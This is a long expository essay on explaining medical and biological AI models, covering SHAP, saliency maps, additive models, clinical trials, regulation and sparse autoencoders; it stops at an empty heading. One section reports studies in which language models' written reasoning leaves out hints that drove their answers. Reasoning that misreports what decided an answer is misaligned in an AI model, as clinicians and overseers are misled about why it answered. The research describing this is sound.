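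Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so learning the pattern would have improved the network's score. The team knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without these patients, but they were more worried about similar errors they couldn't see. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too.

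Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and trained an additive risk model on it. With p for the predicted probability of death, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Every patient starts with the same score, β₀. Each function fⱼ turns one feature, such as age, into points that raise or lower the score. The last sum does the same for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Training determines the shape of each function, which anyone can then view as a graph.

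A baseline risk of about 10 percent corresponds to a starting score of −2.2. In this model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points, and very low blood pressure can add a full point. If nothing else changes the score, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 percent risk of death. A doctor can do this sum on paper and see how much each factor added to the score.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but it showed the effect of asthma in a separate graph, where people could see the error. They could set asthma's contribution to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The graphs also showed that the model treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, probably for a similar reason. The original project had not noticed these two patterns. Using the additive model sacrificed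 little accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which the neural networks had beaten by about 0.02 on this dataset.

But a readable model only helps if its readers recognise the error. Doctors noticed the asthma pattern because they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they could easily overlook a false pattern that matched their expectations. Removing the asthma graph may not fully solve the problem, because the model also uses wheezing, which could likewise make a patient's risk look somewhat lower than it is.

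An additive model also becomes harder to inspect as it grows. Caruana and colleagues built a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, so they presented only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Someone could still check the sum behind each prediction, but nobody is likely to study every graph, so an error like the one about asthma could go unnoticed.

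### Shapley values

A hospital can't always choose an additive model, because a vendor may supply the software or the task may need a more complex model. SHAP is the most widely used explanation method in medicine for models that work from measurements, according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on an idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among its members when some of them achieve more together than separately. In SHAP, the features are the members and the prediction is the winnings. The method starts from the prediction for a patient about whom the model knows nothing. It then adds the patient's features one at a time and records how much each of them changes the prediction. Since the change can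 depend on which features came earlier, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

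Suppose a model gives a baseline risk of 10 percent. Feature A alone raises it to 14 percent, B alone raises it to 20 percent, and both together raise it to 34 percent. The two features can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 34 − 14 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 34 − 20 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 9 | 15 |

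A receives 9 percentage points and B receives 15, which together make up the rise of 24.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this division satisfies three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature receives nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

SHAP is less objective than it sounds, because someone has to decide how to handle the features it leaves out. Most models can't run with missing data, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. It can draw these from all patients or only from those similar to the patient whose prediction is being explained. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

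A feature's contribution also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the predicted risk rises by 0.2 percentage points with each year of age. For a 71-year-old, age contributes 4 percentage points if the average patient in the comparison group is 51, and nothing if the average is 71. Both answers are correct, but a doctor who sees only a bar labelled "age" can't tell which comparison group the software used.

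Other methods of dividing up a prediction make different choices, and their results often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report the assumptions behind an explanation along with the explanation.

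### What a Shapley value does not show

The 9 and 15 points in the example don't show how the two features interact. Separately, A adds 4 points and B adds 10. The other 10 appear only when both are present, and the method gives each feature half. If B were removed and A remained, the prediction would fall from 34 to 14 percent, a drop of 20 points rather than 15. A feature's Shapley value therefore doesn't measure how much the prediction would change without that feature.

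SHAP can also divide credit arbitrarily when two features measure nearly the same thing. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives the example of creatinine, a substance measured in the blood, and eGFR, an estimate of kidney function. If SHAP splits the credit between them, each may look unimportant even though the model relies heavily on kidney function.

The most serious mistake is to read a Shapley value as a causal effect. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified example, blood glucose averages 85 in a healthy person who hasn't eaten. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and diabetes adds 40.

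Suppose the test shows 125. If the patient ate nothing, diabetes is the likely explanation. If she ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, breakfast alone accounts for the result, and diabetes becomes less likely. A good model should take breakfast into account, and SHAP correctly shows that a large breakfast lowers the predicted risk. But a reader could wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

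Martin and Haufe propose a modified calculation that uses a diagram of what causes what, and it gives breakfast no importance. But someone has to know the causes already to draw the diagram. This is reasonable for breakfast and blood sugar, but researchers who want to find out which of 20,000 genes drives a disease don't have such a diagram.

Some researchers who use SHAP also give this warning. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* presents a model that predicts live births after fertility treatment. It states that a high SHAP value for embryo quality doesn't show that improving the embryo would change the chance of a birth.

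An additive model isn't causal either, as Caruana and colleagues say of theirs. A SHAP chart of the neural network from the 1990s might well have revealed the asthma pattern too. The additive model's advantage is that its graphs are the calculation, so correcting a graph also corrects the predictions. Neither method could have shown that intensive care was the reason for the pattern, which the doctors knew from working in hospitals.

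### Heat maps over medical images

A single pixel in a scan means little to a radiologist, so explanations of image models are usually heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. GradCAM does something similar with the network's last image-processing layer, so it highlights larger areas. Guided backpropagation works back from the score to the pixels and discards negative signals along the way.

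A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, where the map of the evidence for a husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a flute. On a heat map of a chest X-ray, a bright patch over the lung could mean that the model responded to a tumour or to a drain that a surgeon had placed there. A radiologist who sees that the patch covers a tumour may assume that the model detected it.

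In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They took a trained network and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps from gradients and GradCAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Some other methods gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the team scrambled several groups of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original maps.

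In a second test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network of the same design on them and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it learns nothing useful about new images. Adebayo and colleagues observe that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have reflected the link between scan and diagnosis. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

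The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. They can be so convincing because organs and tumours have edges, and a map that traces edges will often highlight something of medical interest, whatever the model did.

The tests used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, so the results may not carry over to medical scans. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. On images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

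A method can therefore fail on one task and work on another, so a hospital that wants to rely on heat maps should run the test on its own model and scans. Passing would show only that the maps depend on the model, not that they are accurate, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. A trial with clinicians would be needed to find out whether the maps help radiologists make better decisions.

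### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other, so the text may not describe the calculation that determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of it.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and an accurate account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models' accounts mentioned relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time.

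A model might read a patient's record along with a referral letter in which a senior doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. If the model agrees and cites the patient's breathlessness and fast pulse, those are good reasons for the diagnosis, but they may not be why the model chose it. The model may have simply repeated the senior doctor's suspicion, in which case its answer is not an independent second opinion.

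The 20 percent figure comes from a test that deliberately gives the model an influence it could leave out of its written reasoning. The figure is weak evidence about questions without such an influence, so it doesn't show that most written reasoning is false. Results also differ between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though that work used only one type of hint.

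Difficulty also seems to matter. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which models often kept writing long after settling on an answer. The written steps are therefore probably more informative for a long dose calculation than for a diagnosis the model recognises at once.

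Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a supposedly essential step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The test can't show that the written reasoning is complete, because a model that depends on its written steps may still leave out something important.

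People can also test a model's stated reason by changing the facts it was given. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes tests that change the factor a model called decisive and check whether its answer changes too. A laboratory could do this with the notebook entries that GPT-5 wrote while designing protein recipes. If an entry gives last week's yields as the reason for adding more of an ingredient, the scientists can change those yields, run the model again and see whether it makes the same choice. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. Researchers who have that access can also examine the network's internal activity, for example with sparse autoencoders.

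### The methods compared

| Method | What it shows | To whom | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | How many points each feature adds for any patient | Clinicians and developers, if there are few enough graphs to read | The effects of past treatment can look like facts about the disease |
| LIME | How a model behaves for cases close to one patient | Developers, and clinicians reviewing that patient | The weights may not hold for other patients |
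| Shapley values | How one prediction's distance from a baseline divides among the features | Clinicians reviewing a patient, and developers looking for errors | They hide interactions, depend on the comparison group and are easy to mistake for causes |
| Heat map | Which parts of an image influenced the output | Radiologists and other specialists who read images | It doesn't show what the model found there, and some maps mostly trace edges |
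| Written reasoning | An argument for the answer | Anyone who knows the subject well enough to judge it | It can leave out what decided the answer |

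## Whether medical decisions need explainable models

All of these methods can mislead, so it is worth asking whether hospitals need them. People who want explainable models in medicine usually argue along these lines:

1. Clinicians must be able to detect a model's errors.
2. Doctors owe patients reasons for decisions about their care.
3. People who answer for a decision must be able to justify it.
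4. None of this is possible unless someone can explain how the model reached its output.
5. So medical decisions should not depend on models that nobody can explain.

Few people reject steps 1 to 3 outright. Most of the dispute is about step 4, which is more convincing for some of these duties than for others.

### Errors, patients and accountability

Suppose the man who died of sepsis had been taking paracetamol for pain after his operation. The drug also lowers fever, so his temperature reading would have been normal and the model's estimate of his risk would have been lower. A chart of how each input affected the estimate could have shown this to his nurse, who knew about the paracetamol. Rudin argues more generally that a black box's estimate is hard to combine with facts outside its database, because nobody can tell how much those facts should change it.

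But there are other ways to find errors. The nurse could have examined the patient, and the hospital could have counted how many sepsis cases the model missed. An explanation helps only if somebody reads it, and a nurse with eleven other patients is unlikely to open the chart of a patient whose alarm hasn't gone off.

Explanations seem most useful when a doctor and a model disagree. Hatherley and colleagues call this the "reconciliation" problem, a term borrowed from Maya Krishnan. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask for the colleague's reasons and might learn of a test result she had overlooked. With an opaque model, she can only compare its track record with her own.

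It is less clear what doctors owe patients. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors will have some obligation to follow AI systems that become more accurate than they are, even if nobody can explain those systems to a patient. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a patient needs to hear about the possible treatments and their risks, which her doctor can explain without explaining the algorithm. They think a system that offers only one treatment threatens her autonomy whether or not it is opaque.

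Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues object in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If the model is opaque, neither the patient nor her doctor can find them. This is a strong objection, but disclosure could meet part of it. A manufacturer can disclose that it trained the model to maximise survival even if nobody can interpret the model's weights.

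*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. That fits Bovens's definition of accountability, but different people have different decisions to justify. Durán and Jongsma point out that a doctor can justify relying on an MRI scanner without knowing how it works. A hospital can use a model's test results to justify buying it. Explaining an individual output becomes important when someone challenges it, as the family would by asking why the model put his risk at 6 percent.

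Step 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly concludes that there is a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard in step 4. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Doctors also often weigh a patient's age and other illnesses in ways they can't fully describe.

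Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London therefore wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he wants hospitals to keep checking it in use. He thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

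London also disagrees with the usual reading of the asthma error. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. London is right that a rule limiting the model to its tested task would have prevented this, but somebody first had to notice that the two tasks were different. The researchers noticed because they could read another program's rules.

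Véliz and colleagues point out that many algorithms change, as does the world they describe, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. They imagine a model that learns to suspect severe cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep sending people who live nearby for surgery. The hospital may never find out, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell that it would have been harmless. Even the regular audits that London recommends could miss this. If the model were readable, someone might at least notice that it was adding points for a postcode and ask why.

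Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to understand how it can fail. Developers can also discard a model before testing it on patients if its explanations make no medical sense. The strongest reply to London is probably that his argument depends on thorough testing, which hospitals don't always wait for, as the Epic Sepsis Model showed.

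### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma also base trust on reliability, but they include more than trials. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. If a program calculates doses of chemotherapy, evidence of its reliability could come from:

- comparing its answers with known solutions and with real data
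- checking that its results don't depend on some quirk of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures with similar methods
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that if a second program explains a black box, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against heat maps, some of which stayed almost the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. It doesn't apply to an additive model, which needs no second program to explain it.

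Durán and Jongsma say that a reliable output justifies a belief, but that acting on that belief takes further thought. If a model correctly identifies a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both groups can justify their choice on safety grounds.

The main weakness of this view is that reliability is measured across many patients, while a doctor has to treat the individual patient. If a dosing program is right for 97 patients in 100, she has good reason to trust it, but she has the same reason to trust it for the three patients it gets wrong. To identify those three, she needs information about the individual case.

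### Explanations of single cases

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reliably provide this information. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can be useful across many cases, but a clinician looking at one patient often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition.

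An explanation can make the person reading it more confident without teaching them anything. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Ghassemi would rather use explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

The best reply, from Cinà and colleagues, is that this criticism applies mainly to images. A bright patch on a heat map can mean several things, but a patient's glucose level has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. The nurse in the paracetamol example would only need to see that the model had counted a normal temperature in the patient's favour, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

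### Rudin's alternative

Rudin shares the distrust of post-hoc explanations but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin rejects the usual objection that such models are less accurate, calling it a myth at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but it wasn't based on data.

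Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. The additive pneumonia model also lost little accuracy.

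The strongest reply is that much of medicine is different. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models can't adequately describe many real problems, and cites Watson and colleagues' view that doctors must use whatever produces the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but no readable model can yet do what a large language model does with a referral letter. *No silver bullet* adds that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining.

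Comparing the two models' accuracy doesn't settle the question, because doctors treat patients with the model's help. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 of 100 cancers and doctors catch one of the ten it misses, for a total of 91. If a readable model finds only 87, doctors using it would have to catch more than four of the 13 it misses, or about a third, to do better. Only experiments can show whether readable reasons help doctors that much.

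### The trial by Jabbour and colleagues

The best-known experiment, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested explanations of a black-box model. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

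Each participant was to diagnose two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate.

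| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped by more than 2.3 points. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

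The averages also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If its model behaved like the biased one for a fifth of patients and like the standard one for the rest, the gains and losses would cancel out. With explanations, that share would be about a third. This would be a useful improvement, but the trial was too imprecise to establish it.

The trial is older, having run from April 2022 to January 2023, and it tested one kind of explanation on written cases instead of real patients. Rudin had already criticised explanations of this kind and wants models that don't need them, so the result doesn't refute her position.

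### Newer experiments

Later studies broadly agree that a correct prediction helps clinicians more than its explanation does. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's predictions. It was 88.5 percent when they also saw heat maps, but the additional gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

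Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung disease with a conversational AI. Its explanations took the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy, but they trusted the highlighted text most. Their accuracy was 97.5 percent with a reliable AI and 95.5 percent with a less reliable one, which left little room for any format to improve it. Every doctor also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they are better than none.

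Other results are more favourable. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the AI's output. The radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes another study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

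Some of the good results don't show whether explanations help when the advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so anything that made participants trust it more would have made them more accurate.

Senoner's result is a reason to doubt that the 2023 trial's findings apply to all heat maps. Explanations may work better when specialists are looking for a visible lesion than when general hospital staff are weighing three possible causes of breathlessness. A model's occasional mistakes may also be easier to correct than a consistent bias, because they are more likely to look odd. None of these studies directly compared doctors using an accurate black box with doctors using a readable model, which is the comparison most needed to test Rudin's proposal.

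### The American rule on independent review

American law makes a clinician's ability to review a recommendation part of the test for whether software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

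1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

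Software that fails one of these conditions can be subject to device regulation, though it isn't banned. The X-ray model in Jabbour's trial would fail because it analyses images. The hourly sepsis alarm would probably fail too, since FDA doesn't accept that a clinician has time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. In one of FDA's examples, a program that predicts heart disease risk can escape enforcement, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

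A model doesn't have to be readable to meet the fourth condition. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data for the clinician. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary. So in practice, the rule is closer to Durán and Jongsma's view than to Rudin's.

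### European rights to an explanation

European law gives some rights to the patient directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in 2025, in the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula doesn't meet that standard, and a post-hoc explanation might not either if it uses different features from the model.

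This rule does not cover most clinical AI, because a doctor makes the final decision. But the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that a hospital has automated the decision if its doctors almost always follow a score. Her claim to an explanation would be stronger the less the doctors review the score.

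Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It applies to listed high-risk uses, which include emergency triage and eligibility for public health care, and only if the decision significantly affects the person. Software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list, so a patient whose tumour was missed by such software may have no claim under Article 86. Where the right applies, a hospital can probably satisfy it by explaining what the doctor decided and how she used the model, without explaining the model's weights.

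### Relying on the clinician's review

The American exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely primarily on that recommendation. The trials give little support for this. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians had the X-ray and laboratory results, and in half the cases they also had an explanation. A biased model still made them much less accurate. The FDA itself warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when in a hurry.

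This evidence is indirect, because the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses images. A doctor can check a recommended antibiotic against the guideline that the software cites, which is much easier than judging a heat map. She only needs to know whether the guideline supports the drug for this patient, not how the software chose it. Review is likely to work best for tools like this and worst for risk scores built from dozens of measurements. A description of the training data may help her decide whether to trust such a score in general, but it won't help her spot an error in a particular case.

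The fourth condition also concerns what the software is meant to make possible, and developers don't generally have to show that clinicians catch its errors. FDA says only that some developers may need to do usability testing. A more convincing test would follow Jabbour's design. The developer would plant errors in the recommendations, give clinicians the same information and few minutes they would have at work, and count the errors they find.

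## Whether a biological model's predictions amount to an explanation

A clinician who catches a wrong recommendation protects her patient, even if she never learns how the software chose it. Biologists often want more from a model, because their job is to find out how living things work. They may want a correct prediction, a reliable estimate of confidence in it, and an account of the mechanism behind the result.

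Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the predictions come true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 percent of those days. A forecaster could achieve this using old weather records alone, without knowing why it rains.

### Confidence scores in AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence and gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances around that residue would agree with a structure measured in a laboratory. A score of 90 therefore predicts a close match, but it doesn't mean the residue has a 90 percent chance of being in the right place.

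*pLDDT*, part of a training course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), explains how to read AlphaFold's confidence score. Above 90, AlphaFold has typically placed both the protein's backbone and its side chains accurately. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are not. A score below 50 can mean either that this part of the protein has no fixed shape or that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict its shape, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

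pLDDT is also a local measure. A protein with two rigid parts can score above 90 throughout even if AlphaFold has put the parts at the wrong angle to each other. A separate score, the predicted aligned error, covers this. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error in one residue's position if the predicted and actual structures were aligned on another residue. A chemist designing a drug to fit between the two parts would need to check both scores.

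A high confidence score from AlphaFold can still mislead a biologist about a protein's shape. The protein 4E-BP2, for example, has no fixed structure until it binds to its partner, but AlphaFold confidently predicts a helix. The helix exists only in the bound protein, whose structure was in AlphaFold's training data.

Neither score describes a mechanism. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not the steps by which the chain folds. The shape can help explain other things, such as why a mutation stops a drug from binding, but the explanation also requires a chemist's knowledge of how molecules fit together.

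### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to find out what it has learned. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into components, whereas Shapley values and heat maps only relate the model's inputs to its output.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model that learned by predicting hidden amino acids in natural sequences. For each amino acid, every layer of this model produces 320 numbers, one per neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the 320 numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It works as follows:

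1. The researchers run five million protein sequences through ESM-2 and save the activity of one layer.
2. An encoder converts each set of 320 numbers into 10,240 feature values.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original 320 numbers from the feature values.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the rebuilding error, with a penalty that pushes most feature values to zero.

With x for the original activity, the decoder's attempt to rebuild it is

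x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's fixed pattern across the 320 neurons, and b is a constant. Many combinations of 10,240 features could rebuild 320 numbers. The penalty favours combinations that use few features, which are more likely to correspond to something a biologist would recognise.

The autoencoder receives no biological labels, so the researchers have to match features to biology afterwards. Simon and Zou compared theirs with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database. For each feature and label, they calculated precision, the share of highlighted amino acids that carry the label, and recall, the share of labelled regions that the feature finds. They combined the two as

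F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and counted a match if F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins.

Recall depends on whether one counts amino acids or regions. One feature highlights only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It found all 45 of these domains in the test set with no false positives. Its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 when counted by amino acid, but both are 1 when counted by region. Counting by region is reasonable here, but the threshold is fairly generous, because a feature that finds every labelled region can pass even if only slightly more than a third of the amino acids it highlights carry the label.

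Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons, and the number of distinct biological concepts matched rose from 15 to 143. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the process, no feature matched any of these concepts. The method therefore passed the same kind of control that Adebayo and colleagues used on heat maps. But hundreds of features in the shuffled model still tracked individual amino acid types, so an autoencoder can find simple patterns even in a model that has learned nothing.

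Fewer than a fifth of the features across all layers matched a Swiss-Prot label. Some of the rest may represent biology that nobody has described, and others may mean nothing. An apparent error can also reveal a missing label. One feature was active in a protein that lacked the expected label for a motif called a Nudix box, but a different database confirmed that the protein contains the motif.

Newer autoencoders are built for much larger models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for a protein model with six billion parameters. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and their values for 6.8 billion proteins are public. This gives biologists many more patterns to investigate, but each pattern still needs testing.

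### The prophage feature in Evo 2

The nonprofit Arc Institute trained its model Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model represents elements of protein structure, boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of genes, and prophages (viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how the company and the institute found such features with an autoencoder on layer 26 of the model's 32. For each position in the DNA, the autoencoder expands the layer's 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and keeps only the strongest, on average 64.

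The feature that matched prophages was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. It stayed active even when the Evo 2 team scrambled the spacers, so it can't have been responding to viral sequences there. More likely, the model had learned that DNA next to such repeats usually comes from viruses, so "prophage feature" is only a rough description.

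*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature identified prophages clearly in some genomes but was noisy in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier that used Evo 2's internal activity and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. A feature that looks convincing in a few well-chosen genomes may therefore be much less reliable in others.

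### Testing whether the model uses a feature

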